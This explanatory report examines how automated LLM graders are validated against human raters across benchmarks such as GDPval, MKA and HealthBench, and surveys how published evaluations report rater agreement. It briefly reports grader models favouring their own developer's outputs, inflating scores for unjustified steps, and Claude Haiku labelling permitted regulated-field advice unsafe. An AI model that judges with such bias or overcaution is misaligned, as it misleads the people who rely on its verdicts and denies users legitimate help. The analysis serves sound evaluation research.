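*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals on work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. For 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. A score of 1 meant the expert preferred the model's work, 0 the professional's, and 0.5 a tie. The team removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content, so experts may have recognised some models, such as Grok, which occasionally referred to itself by name.

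Two experts reached 70.8% agreement on this measure, and an expert and the automated grader reached 65.7%. The five-point gap is larger than it sounds, because even random scores agree fairly well. If two raters pick 0, 0.5 and 1 at random and equally often, they match exactly in three of the nine combinations, differ by half a point in four and by a full point in two. Their average agreement is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/9, or about 56%. The experts were therefore 15 points above chance and the grader 10, about two thirds of the experts' margin. If nobody ever gave a tie, chance agreement would be 50% and the grader's margin would be about three quarters of the experts'.

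A grader could also score well on this measure by calling every comparison a tie. Its score would be 50% plus half the share of ties among the experts' verdicts, so if ties made up 31% of those verdicts, it would match the real grader without examining any files. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less directly applicable because their scores are ordered, but linearly weighted kappa uses the same distance between scores and would have corrected for chance agreement.

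People agreed far more closely in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of tasks that require reading blueprints, radiographs, charts and similar files. Its rules are separate criteria, each stating an expected value, tolerance or property. On 50 tasks, three experts who did not know which model had produced a deliverable each judged every selected criterion as pass or fail. The automated grader, GPT-6 Luna, could open the deliverable and run code on it but did not see the task's input files.

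| | Patwardhan and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human-to-human agreement | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Human-to-grader agreement | 65.7% | 96.2% |
| Grader's figure as a share of the human figure | 93% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | about 56% | 57.6% |
| The same share after removing chance | about 67% | about 91% |
| Human-to-human disagreement | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Human-to-grader disagreement | 34.3% | 3.8% |

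Both graders agree with people slightly less often than people agree with each other. MKA's grader disagrees with people 19 times as often as people disagree with each other, while GDPval's does so only 1.2 times as often. MKA's is still clearly the more useful grader, with a kappa of 0.91. How close a grader comes to human agreement is therefore a poor measure of its quality, because how often people agree depends so much on the task. GDPval's experts could weigh style and layout as well as accuracy, while MKA's checked stated facts.

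The 99.8% agreement implies about one mistake per thousand verdicts, remarkably few for people inspecting long and varied files. Singh and colleagues attribute this agreement to objective criteria. They also kept only the more heavily weighted criteria and removed some redundant passing checks, so agreement on the whole benchmark could differ.

Measured against the majority verdict of the three experts, the grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed and failed 2.1% of those they passed. It tended to accept a deliverable that mentioned the right value but committed to another, which is similar to the dispute over the Sydney Harbour Bridge. Overall, it raised scores by about one point. An equal increase for every model would not change the ranking, but an uneven one could, because the leading models' overall scores were only one to four points apart. If the grader's rate of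 wrong passes were seven percentage points higher for one model, that model would gain about two points.

Such differences between models are a realistic concern. GDPval's grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts when grading capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own responses. Singh and colleagues chose a grader from outside Google to avoid favouring Gemini, and see no sign that it favoured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came last. That ranking is weak evidence against favouritism, because Astra might have scored even lower with a neutral grader.

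### Engineers who had seen the graders' verdicts

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on requests that leave out something an experienced engineer would notice, such as a risk of deleting data. It compared three candidate graders with a software engineer on 293 verdicts from five tasks.

| | Agreement on verdicts | Same preferred attempt, out of 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
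| Second engineer | 85% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 |

The match on verdicts may partly reflect anchoring. Where all three graders agreed, both engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it, which could have raised their agreement with the graders and with each other. The study therefore can't show how often either engineer would have agreed with the graders unaided. Each figure also has an interval of roughly seven points either way, wide enough to hide a moderate difference.

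GPT-6 Astra agreed with the engineer on as many criteria as the other graders did, but chose the same attempt as better in only nine of 15 pairs. With so few pairs, this could be due to chance (the 95% interval is 32% to 84%). Astra's disagreements may instead have fallen on criteria that mattered more, or mostly favoured one of the two attempts.

The benchmark's pass rule also magnifies small errors. Each task has about six criteria in the top two levels of severity, and an attempt that misses any of them fails. If a rater judges 85% of criteria correctly and the errors are independent, the rater would pass a flawless attempt only 38% of the time (0.85⁶). A second engineer with the same error rate would do no better, so the two can be equally accurate on single criteria and both be unreliable on the final score.

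The grader that produces the published scores, GPT-6 Sol, was not one of the three. Heiner and colleagues say that it performed on par with frontier graders in an internal comparison, at a much lower price. They also note that Claude models hold the top places, so any bias towards OpenAI's models did not decide those. Bias could still affect the lower places, where GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 32.2%.

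### Physicians and HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is probably the best-known medical example of using human agreement as a yardstick for an automated grader. Physicians judged whether chatbot responses met written criteria, and GPT-4.1 then judged the same responses. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians actually agreed on 77.5%, which would give a kappa of only about 0.36 if every case had exactly two raters.

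HealthBench reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. For two sets of verdicts, the F1 score for "met" is the same measure as the category agreement in the earlier tables. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one. The skewed table with 92% raw agreement has a macro F1 of 0.65, and random verdicts with matching pass rates score about 0.5. Macro F1 is therefore a better measure than raw agreement when most outputs pass.

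*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the HealthBench cases and got 0.707, reproducing the earlier result. It then used the grader to apply 41,180 criteria to the summaries, 85% of them specific to one conversation. The physicians' verdicts cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, so agreement on those is indirect evidence of how well the grader applies the rest.

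*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found that automated graders agreed with physicians somewhat less than physicians agreed with each other. On 52 cases that overlapped with the original physician labels, graders working in English reached a balanced F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 with the physicians, compared with 0.728 among the physicians themselves.

The same paper also shows why the choice of reference matters. Two physicians who rated 911 Japanese items had a balanced F1 of 0.756 with each other, but scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated labels. A grader that scored 0.80 against the adjudicated labels would exceed the physicians' agreement with each other but score below both physicians on the same labels. Adjudicated labels usually contain fewer random errors than one person's, so they are easier to agree with. Suppose three people are each right 90% of the time with unrelated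 errors. Any two of them agree on 82% of outputs, and a grader that is right only 84% of the time also agrees with their majority vote on 82%. A fair comparison scores the grader and each person against a reference that neither helped to make.

### Mistakes that equal agreement can hide

The formula for accuracy is based on the assumption that people and graders find the same outputs hard. If they don't, a grader can make mistakes that no person would make and still agree with people as often as they agree with each other. Suppose 60% of outputs are clear and people always judge them correctly. On each of the other 40%, people split 70 to 30. Two people then agree on 83.2% of all outputs. A grader that always sides with the majority on the hard outputs agrees with a person on 70% of them, compared with 58% for a second person. It can therefore get 8% of the clear outputs wrong and still reach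 83.2% overall.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges with olympiad experience independently mark each model's solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. They also tried OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. Both models gave credit for unjustified steps and inflated scores by a factor of up to 20. Models have become far better at mathematics since, so this result is weak evidence about today's graders. But because a grader's errors can be this one-sided, a comparison with human judges should count false passes and false fails separately instead of relying on one agreement figure.

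A grader can also fall short of human agreement because it is more accurate than people. If people are right 80% of the time but share many of their mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.5, they agree with each other on 84% of outputs. A perfect grader agrees with each of them on only 80%. Cecil and Freedman underrated their error finder in this way when they scored it against unanimous labels that had missed most of the errors. Disagreement with people is therefore a reason to check the disputed outputs against primary sources before blaming the grader.

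Some teams use human agreement to set a formal rule for accepting a grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians judge a model's responses to 159 items, without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. The study set a careful human baseline by scoring each physician against the other two, with a fourth deciding where those two disagreed. It accepts the grader if the grader's macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes their mean.

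Both conditions are lenient. With three physicians, the lower quartile is below the middle score, so the grader can be worse than two of them and still pass. The second condition gets easier to meet as the sample gets smaller, because a small sample gives a wide interval, so a team could get a mediocre grader accepted by collecting too little data to show that it is worse.

### The alternative annotator test

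Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the burden of proof on the grader instead. Their test needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items. For pass-or-fail verdicts it works as follows:

1. Leave out one person, say A.
2. On each output, find what share of the remaining people A's verdict matches, and what share the grader's verdict matches.
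3. Subtract the share of outputs on which the grader matched better from the share on which A did.
4. Test whether this difference is reliably below an allowance, called ε.
5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three people judge 100 outputs, and one of them, A, is compared with the grader on how well each matches the other two. A matches them better on 12 outputs, the grader does on 7, and they tie on 81. The difference is 0.05 in A's favor, with a standard error of about 0.044. If ε is 0.2, the grader easily beats A. If ε is 0.1, it does not, because the data are compatible with a difference of 0.1 or more.

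The allowance, ε, reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so an automated grader can be somewhat worse than an expert and still replace one. This is reasonable when choosing between many cheap labels and a few expensive ones. It seems less suitable for medical or legal verdicts, where experts are expensive partly because their mistakes matter. A team can choose a smaller ε in such cases.

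When A is left out and the other two raters disagree, A and the grader each match one of them, so the output counts as a tie. The test can therefore distinguish A from the grader only on outputs where the other two agree. If a study had only two raters, the method would simply compare human-to-grader agreement with human-to-human agreement and add a significance test.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a grader may pass on a whole rule even though it applies one clause badly.

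Whether a grader passes also depends on the people it is compared with. In one dataset, annotators chose among 16 possible relationships between two words and agreed with each other 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their majority on 39% of items and passed. In another, experts compared chatbot conversations and agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority on 68% of items and failed. Disagreement among people also makes the comparison noisier, so it doesn't always make the test easier. Calderon and colleagues warn that a grader is less likely to pass when the comparison is noisy.

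They prove that the best possible grader under their test always gives the majority verdict. That target is sensible for matters of judgement, where the majority view may be what the researchers want to measure. But for factual correctness, the test counts a grader's correct verdict as a fault whenever most of the human raters are wrong.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects where no fixed group of people labels the same items. It tests whether, across all the human annotations, agreement when using the model is no worse than agreement among the people themselves. This suits large pools of annotators, but it still measures agreement rather than accuracy.

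### Two language models as the two raters

If a model can replace one human rater, a team might use models to replace both. The two models can easily judge outputs without seeing each other's verdicts, and a script can remove system names before either model reads an output. But running the same model twice tests only whether it gives consistent verdicts, so the second rater has to be a different model.

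Different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Choosing two strong models from rival companies therefore only partly avoids shared errors.

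As with people, shared errors raise agreement and make it less trustworthy. If two models are each right 90% of the time, about 1% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong when their errors are independent, and 6% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Different models can also agree on a ranking without agreeing on individual answers. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three small models from different developers graded three systems' answers to 615 business school questions. All three graders ranked the systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 35% of the individual questions. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the unrelated noise, so the overall agreement is good evidence that the choice among these graders hardly affected the ranking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking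 is right, because averaging would not remove a bias that all three graders shared.

In that study's small human check, three annotators wrote their own rules and scored answers before seeing the automated rule or score. On the ten assignments that all three judged, the correlation with the automated scores was 0.54. With only ten assignments, the true correlation could be anywhere from around zero to very strong. The annotators rated 96% of the automated scores as acceptable or mainly acceptable, but by then they had seen those scores.

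On less factual criteria, models can disagree as much as people do. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether chatbot responses were safe. Some responses answered requests involving violence or other obvious harm, and others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people.

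| English responses judged for safety | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and other obvious harm | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |

The negative alpha means that the models agreed slightly less often than chance predicts. The figures imply that about 15% of the verdicts in the second row were "unsafe". More than half of these must have come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that such advice was inappropriate for a language model. The other models labelled most of them safe. The models seem to have applied different definitions of "safe", and a majority vote would have overruled Haiku. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to show which definition people would have preferred.

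Consistent verdicts across languages were not a sign of reliable grading either. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdict on each response in the second group was the same in all six languages tested, but it was grading its own responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes passed an English response that lacked a warning, then failed the Hindi translation for lacking the same warning. In the examples the team read, Gemini was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions, which is a serious weakness for any rule that lists required content.

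Models can differ in strictness, as people do. Borgohain and Mariathas used three frontier models to classify HealthBench's criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement). The models agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classed 91% of the criteria as normative, compared with 76% for GPT-5.2 and 71% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Two models can still save people much of the reading if the team does not treat their agreement as proof. As with two human raters, people who have not seen the verdicts can check all the disputed outputs and a random sample of the agreements. The sample needs to be fairly large. If people check 100 of 1,800 agreements and find no errors, more than 50 of the 1,800 labels could still be wrong at the 95% confidence level. The team should also sample each system separately, in case the error rates differ.

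## Surveys of what published evaluations do and report

Comparing an automated grader with human raters is useful only if the raters' verdicts are sound, and readers can't judge that unless the paper explains how the raters reached them. Several surveys have counted how often papers explain this.

Human evaluations are growing in number but becoming less common relative to automated graders. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, used language models to find papers on long-form text generation at the main language-technology conferences. They counted 446 with a human evaluation in 2023 and 872 in 2025, but the share with one fell from 61% to 43%. In a broader set of text-generation papers, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found that 46% used an automated grader in 2025 and 43% used people. Only 16% of the papers compared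 a grader with people, or about a third of those that used a grader. Some of the others may have relied on a comparison published elsewhere.

### How often papers give the rule

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of human labelling. It covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. In an annotation task, people apply one set of instructions to one set of data, for example to build a dataset or to judge a model's outputs. Papers released their guidelines for 34.1% of tasks and reported training the annotators for 18.7%, but they reported where the annotators came from for 90.4% and how many items they labelled for 86.0%.

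Other surveys give higher figures for guidelines. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full and found guidelines in about half. The 2023 survey *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* covered papers that introduced text datasets. Of those with human annotators, 60% described their labelling scheme, showed the interface or published guidelines.

The surveys sampled different papers and applied different rules for counting guidelines. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted guidelines only if someone could realistically repeat the annotation with them, whereas Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. The stricter definition is more useful for correctness verdicts, because a reader can't learn from a one-sentence description how the raters treated a hedge or a second answer. But it is hard to apply. When two people read the same papers for Kunilovskaya and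 colleagues, they agreed on whether the guidelines met the definition for only 66% of tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, so the 34.1% figure is rough.

Reporting has improved. Papers released guidelines for 20% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 40% in 2022–2025, and the share that reported annotator training rose from 13% to 21%. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of these conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump afterwards. Their overall measure of completeness kept rising, but more slowly than before. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. It may also have had little effect because, as Mei and colleagues point out, authors fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers.

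### Agreement and adjudication

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers named no agreement statistic for 1,605 of the 2,667 tasks (60%) and described no method for resolving disagreements for 2,030 (76%). Both figures include tasks that did not need a statistic or method, such as those with a single annotator per item, so fewer tasks had a real omission. The share without an agreement statistic fell from 66% in the earlier period to 58% in the later one, while the share without a method for resolving disagreements hardly changed. Papers described resolving disagreements by majority vote for 336 tasks, by discussion to consensus for 128, and by an expert or third annotator for 91.

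The 2023 survey found similar results for dataset papers. About half (52%) reported agreement, and 46% of those that needed adjudication did not clearly describe the method. Some teams computed agreement on only part of their data, and about half of those figures came from 200 items or fewer. The survey recommends at least 500. It found no confidence intervals for agreement coefficients.

Throughout the period that Kunilovskaya and colleagues studied, papers that evaluated model outputs reported less than papers that created datasets. Evaluation papers more often left out how annotators were recruited, paid and trained and how quality was controlled. One possible reason is that other researchers will reuse a dataset and want to know where its labels came from. A human evaluation, by contrast, may fill only one table in a paper about a new model, though that table can be the main evidence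 that the model is better.

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had blinded annotators check an automated grader's verdicts on text that models wrote in the role of the user. The grader matched the annotators on 87% of a set of difficult cases, with a kappa of 0.69. The paper states that it did not compute agreement between the annotators because they were meant to cover more material instead. Disclosing this omission makes it less harmful, because readers know that there is no human figure to compare with the 87% and that some of the other 13% could be human mistakes.

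### A language model as the survey's reader

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract data from 1,603 papers instead of having people read them all. They tested the model on 72 tasks that people had labelled and adjudicated.

| Share of labels that match | Two people | Gemini and adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| Name of the agreement statistic | 88.7% | 84.4% |
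| Value of the agreement statistic | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Method of adjudication | 78.9% | 79.7% |

The first row overstates Gemini's performance, because adjudicated labels are usually easier to match than one person's. When the team compared Gemini with the individual annotators instead, the match fell to 74.8%. Gemini identified adjudication methods about as well as a person did, but was clearly worse at finding agreement values, which papers often put in tables. The count of papers that name a statistic is therefore more reliable than any count of papers that give its value.

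The test papers were probably easier to code than average. The team selected 61 but dropped 20 because the coders could not settle how many tasks a paper contained or found its tasks too complicated. The main sample may also make reporting look more complete than it is, since it came from a search for words such as "human evaluation" in titles and abstracts. Papers that mention human judgement there probably describe it more fully than papers that leave it to an appendix.

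Surveys that rely on human coders have similar problems. Mei and colleagues tested agreement on only five papers, where three additional coders matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The 2023 survey has no agreement figure because one author coded every paper, rechecking the work several times.

### Evaluations of medical chatbots

Two reviews from August 2026 cover health research. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged whether a model's answers could be trusted. Twenty-two studies used one or two judges, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more. The other three did not describe their panels clearly.

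Many teams wrote their own rubrics, and very few relied on a validated instrument alone. Five studies did not define their criteria. The reviewers had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, so two studies that both report "useful" answers may have measured different qualities. The review did not record blinding or agreement between raters.

Song, Makhdzir and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, did record both for 24 studies. The table below combines their two classifications.

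| Blinding to the source or model | Agreement statistic | Agreement process described, no statistic | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Partial | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| None, or not reported | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |

Only three of the 24 studies reviewed by Song and colleagues reported both full blinding and an agreement statistic. Six reported neither blinding nor any check on agreement. Seventeen used an evaluation tool made for the study, so readers cannot rely on earlier evidence that the tool works. For their own selection of studies, Song and colleagues reported kappas of 0.72 and 0.79, computed before the reviewers discussed their disagreements.

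Twenty-four studies of one disease are too few to establish how common blinding is in general. All these surveys also sampled only research papers, so they are weak evidence about the reports that AI companies publish with new models.

### Why reporting is an imperfect guide to practice

A team may have taken a step without mentioning it, perhaps because it seemed too ordinary. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say they do not treat missing information as evidence that a step did not happen. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, an earlier survey of machine-learning papers, makes the same point about its own results. Only 22% of the dataset papers in the 2023 survey mentioned a pilot study, for example, but the share that ran one could well be higher.

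A paper may also report a step that failed. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* describes a trial of zinc for the common cold in which blinding failed because zinc has a distinctive taste. A survey based only on the word "blinded" would have counted that trial as successfully blinded, along with any evaluation in which the raters recognised a chatbot by its style.

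The TACRED dataset, which researchers use to train and test programs that recognise relationships in text, is an example closer to correctness verdicts. According to the 2023 survey, its creators inspected 300 finished labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later inspected all the labels and put the figure at 23.9%. Sample size can hardly explain the whole difference, though the survey presents the case as a lesson about small samples. If the 300 labels were a random sample, the 95% interval would run only from about 4% to 10%. The creators probably missed errors or applied a more lenient standard. A survey would still have correctly recorded that they reported an error rate.

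The surveys record whether a paper gives an agreement statistic, but that does not show whether the raters had discussed their verdicts before it was calculated. The kappa of 1.0 that Sadi and colleagues obtained after a second reading would count the same as a first-round figure. The surveys also do not test whether better-reported evaluations reach more accurate conclusions. They support only the claim that readers of many published evaluations lack the information to judge the verdicts for themselves.

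### Existing guidance

Since 2011, medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting studies of rater agreement, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods*, a study of muscle strength, reproduces it. Its recommendations include explaining how the sample size was chosen, describing the raters' training and experience, stating whether they worked independently and what information they had, and giving the uncertainty of each estimate. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* found the 15 items helpful and recommends settling the main statistical questions before a study starts. Evaluation teams should do the same, because they cannot compute agreement later if they store only the final labels.

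GRRAS is a guide to reporting, so following it does not make a study good. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a review protocol from October 2026, had to adapt the GRRAS items to judge quality. GRRAS also has no item on adjudication, because it is meant for studies that measure agreement, and many of those never need a final label.

The best precedent for blinding comes from clinical trials. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a sample of trials published in 2001. More than half of those called "double-blind" did not report who was blinded, and the trials' authors gave 15 different definitions of the term when researchers asked what it meant. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials have therefore recommended since 2010 that authors drop the term and state who was blinded, to what, and how. "Blinded raters" is just as vague in an evaluation of language models,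 as the Hausa study showed.

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, published in April 2026 for studies in which language models answer medical questions, calls for authors to describe how they hid the source of each answer and whether this worked, which they could test by having the evaluators try to identify the AI-generated answers. It also includes a question about whether the team chose its outcomes in advance.

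### What to report

This guidance deals well with who the raters were and what they knew, but less well with what happened to their verdicts afterwards, which readers of a two-rater evaluation also need to know.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The full rule, with any changes and their dates | Raters can read a short rule in different ways |
| Who was blind to what, how, and whether it worked | "Blinded" has several meanings, and style can reveal a system |
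| The size of the overlap sample and how the team drew it | Small or deliberately difficult samples can give misleading agreement |
| The full table of paired verdicts, for each system | Readers can calculate any coefficient and its interval |
| Agreement before adjudication | Discussion raises agreement whether or not the labels improve |
| The adjudication record: who decided, what they saw and which verdicts changed | Settling disputes can favour one system |
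| Each system's score under each rater's labels alone | The result may depend on the rater |

A paper can describe its overlap sample in a sentence or two. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) set aside 100 of their 500 medical test cases to measure agreement, drawn at random in proportion to the four types of task. Doctors often preferred the models of the company that ran the evaluation to GPT-4o. When a company tests its own product, readers have more reason than usual to want the original verdicts as well.

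The last item is easy to overlook because a single table for both systems seems complete. Suppose systems X and Y each wrote 100 of the 200 outputs, and raters A and B disagreed on seven from each. The combined table of their verdicts could then come from either of the following results.

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| X's score by A's verdicts | 85% | 87% |
| X's score by B's verdicts | 82% | 80% |
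| Y's score by A's verdicts | 75% | 73% |
| Y's score by B's verdicts | 72% | 74% |
| X's lead by A's verdicts | 10 points | 14 points |
| X's lead by B's verdicts | 10 points | 6 points |

In the first case, A is slightly more lenient than B towards both systems, and X's lead is the same by either rater's verdicts. In the second, A is more lenient towards X and B is very slightly more lenient towards Y, so X's lead is more than twice as large by A's verdicts as by B's. Raw agreement and kappa are the same in both cases, so the difference is visible only in separate results for each system and rater.

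A team can supply most of this in one spreadsheet with a row for each output that lists the system, both original verdicts, the final label and who decided it. The 2023 survey recommends publishing individual annotators' labels alongside the adjudicated ones. If the outputs contain private information, such as patients' records, the team can leave out the text and still publish the verdicts. For X and Y the file would have 200 rows, and the researchers would have had to record nearly all of that data to produce their results.
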